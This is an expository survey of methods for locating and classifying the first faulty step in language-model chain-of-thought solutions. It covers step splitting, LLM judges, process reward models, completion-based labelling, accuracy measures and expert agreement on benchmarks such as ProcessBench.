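# Locating the first faulty step in chain-of-thought solutions and classifying the error: methods and the reliability of LLM judges

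## The two labelling tasks and how they are scored

Large language models answer hard questions by writing out their working step by step before they state a result. This written answer is called a chain-of-thought solution, or a trace. When a trace goes wrong, researchers usually want to know which step went wrong and what kind of mistake the model made. Reading traces by hand is slow, and for advanced mathematics it takes an expert, so many studies use a second language model, the judge. The judge reads the problem and the solution and returns two labels. The first label gives the location of the first faulty step, meaning the earliest step that introduces an error of its own. The second gives the type of error, which can be a wrong idea or fact (a conceptual error), an unsuitable approach (a method error), or a slip in carrying out a suitable approach (an execution error).

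Error locations are useful training data. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected 800,000 human labels that marked individual steps as positive, negative or neutral (technically valid but misleading or unhelpful). They used the labels to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores every step of a solution. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, had a small model compare its own failed solutions with reference solutions, find the first error and rewrite that step. On 334 competition problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each, continuing from the faulty step reached the right answer 0.07% of the time, while continuing from the rewritten step did so 1.56% of the time.

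The type of error matters more for diagnosis. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified the failures in long traces from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Deductions that earlier results did not support led to wrong answers, whereas abandoning a workable approach mostly wasted time. A tutor needs to know both where the error is and what type it is, because a pupil who has misunderstood a theorem needs a different explanation from one who dropped a minus sign, and a comment on the wrong line helps neither.

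### A worked example

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PROCESSBENCH*, published 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems in which experts had marked the earliest error. One of the problems asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The model Qwen2-7B-Instruct answered in five steps, which the benchmark counts from 0:

- Step 0: cosine has a period of 360°.
- Step 1: 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
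- Step 2: cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.
- Step 4: n = 28.

Steps 0 and 1 are true. Step 2 is not, because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. A calculator settles it: cos 208° is about −0.88 and cos(−28°) about +0.88. Oddly, the words of the step are fine. The graph of cosine is symmetric about 180°, but that symmetry gives cos θ = cos(360° − θ), hence cos 208° = cos 152°, and the right answer is 152. The experts' label is 2. (Whether the model misunderstood the symmetry or only miswrote the formula is a question of type.)

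Graders can disagree about the steps after the first error. Step 3 is a true statement about cosine. Step 4 is a propagated error, meaning that it reasons validly from an earlier wrong result, and its conclusion is false. A grader who checks whether each step follows from the previous ones will pass step 4, but one who checks whether it is true will fail it. Zheng and colleagues avoid this dispute by asking only for the earliest error. Lightman and colleagues also stopped at the first incorrect step, partly to keep the cost of labelling down.

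For a solution with steps s₀ to sₙ₋₁, the judge returns one number i from {−1, 0, …, n − 1}, where −1 means that every step is correct and any other value is the index of the first faulty step. The judge thus performs both detection, which is deciding whether the solution contains an error, and localisation, which is identifying the faulty step. Checking the final answer is not enough for either task. Zheng and colleagues report that, among solutions to the benchmark's hardest problems that reached the right answer, 51.8% contained a faulty step.

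### Three meanings of "the step that went wrong"

The cosine solution contains one mistake, which affects every step after it. Longer solutions are messier. An invented example is a solution for the area of a rectangle with perimeter 20 and one side of 4, where the correct answer is 24.

- Step 0: the two sides add up to 20, so the other side is 16.
- Step 1: no, the perimeter counts each side twice, so the sides add up to 10 and the other side is 6.
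- Step 2: no rectangle with this perimeter has a larger area.
- Step 3: the area is 4 × 6 = 28.
- Step 4: the answer is 28.

The first false step is step 0, but the solver corrects it at once. The first error that is never corrected is in step 2, a false remark (a square of side 5 actually has area 25) that no later step depends on. A competent solver continuing from step 2 would still almost certainly reach 24. Success first becomes unlikely after step 3. Careful annotators could therefore correctly label this solution 0, 2 or 3, depending on how they define the first error.

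Published studies use each of these meanings. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) label the first false step in physics solutions, even if the solver later repairs it. Their instructions give the example of a solution that says in step 2 that a body falls from height 2R when the problem states R, then makes a separate mistake in step 7 that determines the numerical answer. They label step 2 because deciding which error caused the wrong answer would require a further, less reliable judgement.

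When models backtrack, the natural errors to label are the ones they leave unrepaired. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) proposes removing whatever the solver has retracted and grading only the derivation that remains. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) do something similar in *OPV* by having a model first summarise the trace, leaving out trial and error and overturned assumptions, so that the judge sees a linear sequence of steps. A summary of the rectangle solution might well drop the remark in step 2 too, and the label would then fall on step 3.

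The chance of success can be measured, given enough computing time. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted a coding agent many times from points along 47 failed runs and counted how often it went on to succeed. If V(hₜ) is the probability of success after step t, the loss at step t is V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ), and the decisive step is the one with the largest loss. Four judges, asked for the first mistake in the same runs, gave 162 labels. At 107 of the labelled steps the chance of success did not fall at all, and only 7 labels named the decisive step. A "first mistake" label is therefore poor evidence of what caused a failure, though this does not show that the judges were bad at finding false steps. The decisive step also depends on the solver, since a stronger agent might recover from a step that ruins a weaker one. A step can be decisive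 without containing anything false, as when a solver picks an approach it cannot finish.

The same distinction applies to training PRMs. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) separates models that judge whether a step is correct from value models, which estimate the chance of reaching a right answer from that step. Labels made by sampling many completions from a step estimate that chance, even when their users call them correctness labels. Some definitions combine the two criteria. For example, *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) counts a segment as invalid only if its error prevents the solver from reaching the correct answer.

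### Rules for propagated errors, exploration and missing justification

Propagated errors come after the first faulty step, so they never change its location, but they do change any score that counts steps. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, a benchmark of olympiad solutions with a human label on every step, mark as wrong any step derived from an earlier mistake, as a strict competition marker would. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, label a step wrong if it builds on an error ("error propagation") and right if it corrects the error or makes a sound fresh start ("error cessation"). They do this because long traces often recover, and labels that stop at the first error ignore the recovery. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, a later step counts as wrong only if it relies on the earlier false claim, and it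 then takes the type of the original error. Without such a rule, one early misconception followed by five lines of sound algebra could be counted as six errors of different types.

How the labelling rules treat exploration can change which step counts as the first faulty one. Under the rules of Yeadon and colleagues, a solver may propose an approach, test it and drop it without penalty, but a false claim made along the way is still an error. The labelling prompt in *VersaPRM* (2025) is stricter and counts a step that leads to a dead end as bad. For Li and colleagues, abandoning an approach is justified unless it could still have worked, in which case it is a failure. The text may read the same in both cases ("Alternatively, …"). In one of their logic-puzzle traces, the solver contradicts its own assumption at step 90 and correctly retracts a case at step 112. A PRM missed the contradiction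 and flagged the retraction.

The rules conflict on missing justification. Zheng and colleagues count a missing condition or justification as an error if it affects the validity of the solution. Pandit and colleagues give no credit for "X follows from Y" when the solver has not established Y. Yeadon and colleagues do not label a plausible but unsupported claim as false; if the solver skips a derivation and the next step is wrong, they label the next step. The rules differ partly because most of the olympiad problems ask for proofs or other open-ended arguments, where the justification itself is marked, while the physics questions ask for a definite answer. But a judge that follows one rule will lose points on a benchmark labelled under another, even if its reasoning is sound.

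### Measures of accuracy

Exact localisation accuracy is the share of erroneous solutions for which the judge names the labelled step. Within-one-step accuracy also counts answers one step before or after it. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge on 100 erroneous and 100 correct solutions from ProcessBench, with reference solutions supplied. The judge's exact accuracy was 85%, and its within-one-step accuracy was 94%. It marked 97 of the 100 correct solutions as correct.

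That last figure has to enter the score somehow, or a judge could do well by complaining about everything. Let E be the accuracy on erroneous solutions and C the accuracy on correct ones. Then

balanced accuracy = (E + C) / 2

balanced F1 = 2EC / (E + C)

With E = 85% and C = 97%, balanced accuracy is 91.0% and balanced F1 is 90.6%. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, so it drops sharply when either is low. Zheng and colleagues call it F1, which can be confusing because ordinary F1 combines recall (the share of errors caught) with precision (the share of flags that are right). The name "balanced F1" comes from Pandit and colleagues.

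E can be computed strictly or leniently. Wu and colleagues use three criteria, which require the judge to name the exact step, to come within one step, or only to say that there is an error somewhere. On the same solutions, the accuracy they report for Qwen3-Max-Preview is 83.2% under the first criterion, 89.4% under the second and 95.4% under the third. Two published scores are comparable only if they use the same criterion.

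If a judge flags every one of 100 erroneous and 100 correct solutions, its detection recall is 100% and its accuracy on correct solutions is zero. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as coin-flipping, and its balanced F1 is 0. With 90 erroneous and 10 correct solutions, its ordinary F1 would be about 95%, but both balanced figures would be unchanged. Yeadon and colleagues tested a model that came close to this, deepseek-v4flash, which flagged 94.5% of all traces. It caught 97.2% of the erroneous traces and passed 7.8% of the clean ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.525. It would have ranked first of eight by recall alone.

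A judge can also fail in the opposite way, by accepting every step. When Pandit and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B locate the first error, it had a balanced accuracy of 49.4% and a balanced F1 of 2.5%. Together, these scores are possible only if the two underlying accuracies were about 98% and 1%. The 1% is almost certainly the share of errors located, because weak judges in that study tended to accept nearly every step.

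### Chance and kappa

A judge that guesses at random is right half the time on detection. On localisation, a judge that picks a random step in an n-step solution is exactly right with probability 1/n, and within one step of the error with probability (3n − 2)/n² if the error is equally likely to be at any step. These probabilities are 20% and 52% for 5 steps, and 10% and 28% for 10 steps. Erroneous solutions in ProcessBench average 5.3 steps for grade-school problems and 8.9 for one of the olympiad sets, so the same raw accuracy is further above chance on the harder problems. In a trace of more than fifty steps, the chance of picking the exact step is below 2%.

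Pandit and colleagues set the random baseline at 50 both for detecting an error and for naming the first one, but 50 is too high for the second task. Their solutions average 9.3 steps, so a judge that flipped a coin to decide whether there was an error, and then picked a step at random, would score a balanced F1 of about 10. Scores of 30 or 40 for naming the first error are therefore poor but above chance.

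The number of steps is also partly the researcher's choice. Zheng and colleagues found that solvers placed line breaks inconsistently, so the researchers removed all the breaks and had a model divide each solution again. Yeadon and colleagues told the solvers to number their own steps. Dividing the same solution into more steps lowers the chance rate and makes an exact match harder.

Allowing a margin of one step often doesn't improve judges' results relative to chance. When Yeadon and colleagues allowed this margin for judges working without a reference answer, average accuracy rose by 0.111, but the accuracy of random placement rose by 0.136. They correct for chance with a skill score, (L − L_chance)/(1 − L_chance), where L is the observed accuracy and L_chance is the accuracy of random placement. The score was 0.199 for the exact step and 0.201 within one step. Random placement is a weak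 baseline, because judges flag early steps more often than late ones.

Kappa applies the same correction to agreement between two labellers, neither of whom need be right:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two judges classify the same errors, and each calls 70% of them execution errors, 20% conceptual and 10% method. By chance they would agree on 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the cases. If they agree on 77%, kappa is 0.23/0.46 = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The correction is usually smaller for locations. If two labellers spread their choices evenly over the steps of ten-step solutions, they would agree on the exact step 10% of the time by chance. If they agree on half of the solutions,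 kappa is 0.4/0.9, or 0.44.

Using kappa to compare error types assumes that both labellers are classifying the same error. If one judge puts the mistake at step 2 and the other at step 5, they may both answer "conceptual" even though they are classifying different errors.

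## Methods for locating the first faulty step

Every method for locating an error returns the position of a step, so the solution must first be split into steps. Where it is split can change which step the method identifies.

### Cutting a solution into steps

Most researchers start a new step at every blank line. This rule is easy to apply, but it works only if the solver left blank lines between steps and nowhere else. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) note that a blank line can fall inside a piece of code, a multi-line derivation or a list of cases, and that a solver that uses single line breaks may produce one enormous step. They therefore start a new step only where the blank line follows a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. To avoid fragments, *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) joins any step shorter than 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the next one.

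A language model can also split solutions into steps, using meaning instead of punctuation. When Zheng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct split the ProcessBench solutions, it altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of them. They discarded any solution whose final answer changed, though that check would miss a change to an intermediate step that left the final answer the same. Wang and colleagues chose not to use a model to split long traces because its splits vary between runs and it may not copy the text faithfully. If the model corrects an error while copying, the judge can no longer detect it.

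The label for the first faulty step depends on how the solution is divided into steps. Experts gave the cosine solution from ProcessBench the label 2. Joining its first two steps would change the label to 1, and splitting step 1 into a subtraction and a conclusion would change it to 3, although the mistake would be the same. Long steps also make the error type harder to assign, because one step may contain both a conceptual error and an arithmetic slip.

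### One prompt over the whole solution

In the simplest method, the judge receives the problem and the whole solution with its steps numbered, and returns a single step number or −1. This takes one call. On the cosine problem, the model QwQ-32B-Preview tested the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) with θ = 30°, found that the two sides had opposite signs, and answered 2. Zheng and colleagues ran each open model eight times and took the most common answer, which requires eight calls per solution.

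A researcher can also prompt the judge for a verdict on every step and take the first step marked wrong. Pandit and colleagues compared the two prompts on 23 judges. Asking for every verdict raised balanced accuracy for 19 of them but balanced F1 for only 12. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10 points of balanced F1, while ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B lost nearly 12. Pandit and colleagues suggest that the longer task makes a judge look more closely at each step, which helps only if the judge can check the step.

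The scores of one weaker judge, Qwen2.5-72B, fit that explanation. When the longer prompt replaced the direct one, its balanced accuracy rose from 26.5% to 48.1%, but its balanced F1 fell from 16.4% to 10.7%. These figures imply that its accuracies on the two classes of solution changed from about 43% and 10% to about 90% and 6%. It had almost certainly started to accept nearly every solution as correct. Pandit and colleagues advise testing both prompts on the judge one plans to use.

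Wang and colleagues ask the judge for a list of defects. Each entry explains the mistake, cites the steps concerned, quotes the text and gives a severity from neutral to fatal. The judge also rates how specific each complaint is, from 1 to 5, and reports only those that score at least 4. In one olympiad trace, the solver claimed that every root of rᵏ + rᵏ⁻¹ + … + r − k = 0 other than 1 has absolute value below 1. The judge cited step 3 and pointed out that for k = 2 the polynomial is (r − 1)(r + 2), which has the root −2. A person can check that complaint in seconds, but would have to reread the step if the judge had answered only "3". On Pandit and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.4's balanced F1 over individual steps was only slightly lower with this prompt (83.9%) than with a simple one (85.3%).

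### One step at a time

A judge can instead check one step per call, given the problem and the solution up to that step. The first step it rejects is labeled the first faulty step. A solution with n steps takes up to n calls. Because the judge rereads all the earlier steps on each call, checking a ten-step solution can mean reading 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 steps, compared with 10 if it read the solution once.

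Hiding the later steps from the judge prevents a wrong final answer or a confident continuation from influencing the verdict, but it also hides any repair. In the rectangle example, the solver wrongly claims that the other side is 16, then withdraws the claim in the next step. A judge that has seen only the first step cannot know about the withdrawal. Stepwise judging therefore works well for finding the first false step but is poorly suited to finding the first unrepaired one. *Right Is Not Enough* also judges each step in a separate call, but it shows the judge the later steps.

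The main weakness is that false alarms accumulate. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, independently of one another. The chance that it passes all ten steps of a correct solution is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so it rejects 40% of correct ten-step solutions. Erroneous solutions suffer as well, because an early false alarm ends the search before the judge reaches the real mistake. If the error is in the tenth step, the judge gets that far only 63% of the time (0.95⁹). To reject no more than 5% of correct ten-step solutions, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per step.

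Real false alarms are probably not independent. A judge that misreads the notation may object to five steps of the same solution, so false alarms would affect fewer solutions than the formula predicts. But the problem gets much worse in long traces. Yang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro locate the first errors in failed attempts at hard problems, and more than 60% came after the 50th step. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 5% of correct steps, a stepwise judge would accept 50 correct steps in a row less than 8% of the time.

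### A process reward model with a threshold

A PRM reads the solution once and gives each step a score, usually between 0 and 1. The researcher picks a threshold and takes the first step that scores below it, or −1 if none does. This takes little compute, since a PRM is often a small model and writes no reasoning. But the result depends heavily on the threshold. If five steps score 0.98, 0.95, 0.71, 0.40 and 0.88, a threshold of 0.5 selects the fourth step and 0.8 selects the third.

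For PRMs that return scores instead of yes-or-no predictions, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best balanced F1 on grade-school problems and used it on harder ones, but it did not transfer well. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Skywork-PRM-7B passed 82.9% of the correct grade-school solutions but only 41.9% of the correct solutions to problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest set. The Omni-MATH solutions are longer (7.4 steps on average against 5.1), so there are more steps at which a false alarm can occur. At a constant false-alarm rate per step, however, the extra length would lower the pass rate only to about 76%. Most of the drop must therefore come from lower scores on correct steps of hard problems.

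Some PRMs also seem to grade the answer more than the reasoning. The same researchers, who build Alibaba's Qwen models, scored solutions with several published PRMs and checked which step scored lowest. For four of the PRMs, including Skywork-PRM-7B, it was the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually states the answer, so a low score there may mean that the PRM detected a wrong answer but not the error that caused it.

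### Completing the solution from each step

The remaining automatic method needs no judge at all, only a reference answer. Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They cut a solution after the step and had another model, the completer, finish it eight times. The soft estimate of the step's quality is the share of completions that reach the reference answer:

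soft estimate = (completions with the right answer) / (all completions)

A step's hard estimate is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 if all fail. The method labels the first step with a hard estimate of 0 as the first faulty step.

Here is an invented example with eight steps, numbered from 1. The problem asks how many integers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 2 or 3 but not of 5. The correct answer is 54, but the solver gets 51.

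| Step | Solver's text | Completions that reach 54 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 50 multiples of 2. | 6 of 8 |
| 2 | There are 33 multiples of 3. | 6 of 8 |
| 3 | There are 16 multiples of 6. | 7 of 8 |
| 4 | So 50 + 33 − 16 = 67 numbers are multiples of 2 or 3. | 7 of 8 |
| 5 | Of these, 10 are multiples of 10. | 7 of 8 |
| 6 | And 6 are multiples of 15. | 5 of 8 |
| 7 | So 10 + 6 = 16 of them are multiples of 5. | 0 of 8 |
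| 8 | The answer is 67 − 16 = 51. | 0 of 8 |

Step 7 counts 30, 60 and 90 twice. Every completion that builds on this error then subtracts 16, so the success rate drops to zero and the label for the first faulty step is 7.

Eight completions at each of eight steps make 64, which is a lot of computation for one label. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number with a binary search, as part of its OmegaPRM algorithm. The search tests the middle of the solution first. If any completion from there succeeds, the search continues in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. In the example, it tests step 4 (7 successes), step 6 (5 successes) and step 7 (none), and stops after 24 completions. With k completions per test and M steps, the number of completions grows as k log M instead of kM, so a 64-step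 solution needs six tests instead of 64. Luo and colleagues collected more than 1.5 million step labels this way.

An example in their paper follows the same path, with success rates of 0.25 after step 4, 0.5 after step 6 and 0 after step 7. Steps 4 and 6 are both correct, but the rate doubles between them, probably because the completer has less left to do after step 6. A rise or a moderate fall in the success rate is therefore weak evidence about whether a step is correct.

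### Two ways that completions mislead

Suppose step 3 had been "100/6 is about 16.7, so there are 17 multiples of 6", and step 4 had begun "Wait, 17 × 6 is 102, so there are 16". Step 3 is now false, but it counts as correct if even one of the eight completions from it catches the slip. The binary search would not test step 3 anyway, because it would find successes at step 4 and move on to the second half. The label would still be 7, which is right for a study of unrepaired errors, but a study of first false steps would need the label 3.

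A completer can also reach the correct final answer without correcting the false step, for instance when that step is a side remark or when a second error cancels it. Comparing final answers cannot detect these cases.

The opposite failure happens on hard problems, where all the completions sampled from a correct step may fail. If the completer succeeds from a correct step with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 5% and k = 8, about 66% of such steps would be mislabeled as faulty. Reducing that to below 5% would take 59 completions per step, or about 300 if p were 1%.

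However, extra completions make the first failure worse, so no value of k suits both cases. If a faulty step still leads to the right answer 2% of the time, 300 completions will almost certainly include a success, and the hard estimate will mark the step as correct.

The 334 problems that defeated Yang and colleagues' small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, show how little the success rate can reveal. From the point just before the labelled error, the model succeeded in 0.073% of its continuations, and with the faulty step included it succeeded in 0.071%. Completions could not have found the error from a difference that small. (The model itself had located the errors with the help of reference solutions, and some of the locations may be wrong, which would also shrink the difference.)

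Zheng and colleagues add that the labels depend on the completer. The same step can count as correct with a strong completer and as faulty with a weak one, so the labels may be unreliable for solutions written by other models. *SCAN* (2025) identifies heavy computation and a high share of wrong labels as the method's two main problems. Binary search reduces the computation but not the share of wrong labels.

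### Combining completions with a judge

The Qwen developers compared three sources of step labels by training a PRM on each and testing it on ProcessBench. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once using eight completions per step and once using a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They trained the third PRM on about 264,000 human-labelled samples. The average balanced F1 was 40.1% with completion labels, 46.5% with judge labels and 56.5% with human labels, even though the human-labelled set was the smallest.

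The ranking of the two kinds of labels reverses between grade-school and olympiad problems, which the averages don't show. On grade-school problems, the PRM with completion labels scored 74.0% and the PRM with judge labels 60.9%, but on the olympiad problems in Omni-MATH they scored 19.8% and 36.1%. On OlympiadBench, the PRM with completion labels passed only 41.3% of correct solutions, against 97.1% for the PRM with judge labels. One would expect this if many correct steps in the training data had no successful completion. But a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data, which also came from completions, passed 93.8% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions and located only 7.4% of the errors.

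The developers then kept only the roughly 40% of solutions for which the completions and the judge agreed on the location of the error. A PRM trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge labels, and much better than one trained on all the completion labels, so the filter evidently removes many bad labels. The two methods, both common, disagreed about the location in the other 60% or so. Agreement between them does not guarantee a correct label, because the completions will miss a false step that does not affect the answer, and the judge may miss it too. The filter probably also discards hard solutions more often than easy ones.

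They also tested how many of the eight completions had to succeed for a step to be labelled correct. Requiring only one worked best, and results got worse as they required more. With their completer, rejecting correct steps seems to have done more damage than accepting faulty ones.

### Training on few step labels and many outcomes

Outcome labels, which say only whether the whole solution succeeded, are far cheaper than step labels. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, use them as weak evidence about the steps. Their PRM estimates two probabilities at each step t. The break probability αₜ is the chance that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and the repair probability βₜ is the chance that it resolves an earlier error. If vₜ is the probability that the reasoning is sound after step t, then

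vₜ = vₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − vₜ₋₁)βₜ

Suppose the reasoning so far is certainly sound and the next step has a break probability of 0.9. The score falls to 0.1. If the step after that has a repair probability of 0.8 and no chance of breaking anything, the score rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. An ordinary PRM scores each point in the solution separately, without calculating the score from the previous one.

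The link lets an outcome label train the earlier steps, since the last score depends on every break and repair before it. Gan and colleagues used a random fifth of the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected, and added three solutions with outcome labels for every one with step labels. The human labels stop at the first error, so most of what the PRM learns about repairs must come from the outcomes. In principle, its scores could locate either the first false step, where the score first falls, or the first unrepaired error, where the score falls and doesn't recover. However, Gan and colleagues highlight improvements over the Qwen team's PRM of 5.6% in guiding a search for solutions and 2.1% in reinforcement learning. Those gains show that the scores are useful to a solver, but they don't measure how well the scores identify the step an expert would mark.

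### The first critical error in InT

Yang and colleagues need the first error that derailed the solution, because InT replaces that step and lets the solver continue. Their method takes the problem, a reference solution and a failed trace cut at blank lines. In a single query, the model works through the problem with the reference solution as a guide, then writes a log that checks each numbered step of the trace. For every issue in the log it applies two tests:

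- The step contains a factual error or a logical fallacy that invalidates the current line of reasoning.
- No later step corrects or disputes it.

The first issue that passes both tests is the first critical error. In the rectangle example, the false side length in step 0 fails the second test because the solver corrects it, and the false remark about larger areas in step 2 fails the first test because nothing depends on it. The first critical error is therefore in step 3, where the solver multiplies 4 by 6 and gets 28.

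The model then writes a replacement step and checks that it does not give away the answer, that it includes the key insights and that it comes no later than the critical error. This takes much less computation than completing the solution from every step, but it works only where a reference solution exists. Comparison is also harder when the solver took a different approach from the reference, so some researchers first rewrite the reference to match.

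In one of the published logs, a model found the right step for partly wrong reasons. The problem was to find the smallest possible number of distinct blocks of 2025 consecutive terms in an infinite sequence of integers that never becomes periodic. The solver claimed that a sequence with finitely many such blocks must eventually become periodic. The model marked this claim, in step 14, as the critical error. The claim is false because a sequence of 0s and 1s has only finitely many blocks of any given length but need not ever become periodic. However, the log also contains the statement that the claim holds for sequences with finitely many values, which the next paragraph contradicts. Anyone who used the explanation to classify the error would have to choose between the two statements.

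The reference solution seems to matter a lot. The success rate on the 334 hard problems was 1.56% when the model had a reference while writing its replacement step and 0.17% when it did not. This gap does not isolate the effect on localisation, because the reference also helps the model write a better replacement. Qwen3-4B, a version of the model built more for reasoning than for following instructions, sometimes broke format by starting to solve the problem halfway through the comparison or leaving out the tags that marked its proposal.

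### Solutions written as discrete thoughts

A researcher who controls how the solver writes does not need to split the text into steps afterwards. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Thought-ICS, which prompts the solver for one thought at a time. A thought is a single observation, calculation or deduction with a marker at the end, and each prompt includes all the earlier thoughts. When the final answer is wrong, the same model reads the numbered thoughts and identifies the first faulty one. The system then resumes from the thought before it.

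They tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. For comparison, the models also wrote ordinary chain-of-thought solutions and quoted the passage they identified as the error. The text before the chosen point was free of errors in 60–80% of cases with discrete thoughts and in 30–45% with ordinary solutions, where the models tended to choose a point too late in the text.

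Choosing a location with no errors before it is easier than matching the reference location exactly. A model that always chose the first thought would score 100% on the easier measure. Most of the larger models' choices fell on or near the reference location, so they were not doing this, but the smaller models missed the first error more often.

Three other language models, not people, supplied the reference locations. Their locations matched exactly in 51% of the solutions and were within one thought of each other in 74%. Where they differed, Samanta and colleagues used the earliest. For ordinary solutions, the three agreed in only 58% of cases, even with a margin of 10% of the solution's length. Some of the gap between the two formats may therefore come from a less reliable reference. The formats also used different solutions and different forms of reply, and giving a number is easier than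 quoting a passage exactly.

Another result depends less on the exact reference. The models reached the right answer two to four times as often when they continued from a partial solution that the reference marked as error-free as when they continued from one that still contained a mistake. Part of that advantage could come from going back further and redoing more of the work. Even so, the results favour asking for numbered, self-contained steps when a study generates its own solutions, though this method can't help with existing traces.

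## How well experts agree on where a solution first goes wrong

On easy problems, people agree almost perfectly about the first faulty step. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, had at least three annotators with no special expertise mark the first mistake in each solution to four kinds of simple problem, including alphabetical sorting and multi-step arithmetic. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle more than two labellers, was between 0.979 and 0.998. In one example, the model had four words to sort but listed only three of them in its fourth step, a mistake that takes no expertise to spot. The researchers had picked these tasks partly because the mistakes would be unambiguous. Experts agree much less often on olympiad mathematics and advanced physics, where mistakes can be ambiguous.

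### ProcessBench and the rule of three matching labels

Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, who first had to pass an exam and complete a tutorial. Even these experts hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them the reference solutions but told them to still check the model's own steps.

Three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three had given the same label. The researchers discarded a solution if no three of the five labels matched, which removed about 30% of all solutions.

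| Problem set | Erroneous solutions: first three experts agreed | Erroneous solutions: five experts needed | Correct solutions: first three experts agreed | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 23.1% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 26.6% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

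Experts agree more readily on correct solutions, partly because experts who find an error can still disagree about where it is. The agreement figures also leave out the discarded solutions. If 30% of the erroneous Omni-MATH solutions were discarded, the first three experts agreed on only about a third of the original number (0.7 × 47.8%). The true share is probably lower, since the hardest solutions must have caused a disproportionate number of the disputes.

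These figures make it possible to estimate how a single expert would score if ProcessBench graded experts as it grades judges. *SpeechCritic* (2026), a study of models that assess speech, gives the formula:

reference accuracy = (1/N) Σ cᵢ/Rᵢ

Here N is the number of items, Rᵢ is the number of people who labelled item i, and cᵢ is the number who chose the label that the panel adopted. For the erroneous Omni-MATH solutions, 47.8% needed three experts, 25.6% needed four and 26.6% needed five, so the estimate is

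0.478 × 3/3 + 0.256 × 3/4 + 0.266 × 3/5 ≈ 0.83

The same calculation gives 0.90 for GSM8K and 0.85 for the erroneous solutions of all four sets combined. Claude Opus 5.5 named the exact step in 85% of the erroneous solutions in Theron's test, so it did about as well as a single panel member. The estimate somewhat overstates the experts' accuracy, because each expert helped decide the label.

### What discarding disputed solutions does to a score

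ProcessBench leaves out the 30% of solutions on which at most two of the five experts chose the same label. No judge could match a randomly chosen expert on those solutions more than 40% of the time. Someone who uses a judge to study a model's failures can't leave such solutions out, and should expect the judge to match experts less often than it does on ProcessBench. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may come from particularly hard problems, and that some of the remaining labels may be wrong.

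Filtering can raise published agreement rates in the same way. *AudioProcessBench* reports that two people agreed on the position of the error more than 95% of the time, measured on solutions for which two language models had already agreed about every step. The researchers had also removed solutions with poor reasoning or badly divided steps before the human annotation. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often people would agree on solutions where the models disagreed.

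Zheng and colleagues discarded a small group of solutions from ProcessBench, under 1% of cases and mostly for olympiad problems, in which the experts found every step correct although the final answer did not match the reference. Either the reference was wrong or at least three experts had overlooked the same error. The mismatched answers exposed these cases. If experts overlook an error in a solution that reaches the right answer, there is no mismatch to expose it, and the solution stays in the benchmark labelled as correct.

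The last column of the table gives the share of right-answer solutions in which the experts found a faulty step. This share rises steeply with difficulty, so a right answer is good evidence of sound steps on easy problems but not on hard ones. The ProcessBench labels do not separate harmless errors from those that the answer depends on, so the Omni-MATH figure does not show that half of the right answers there were lucky.

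### The physics study's pilot and its two sets of labels

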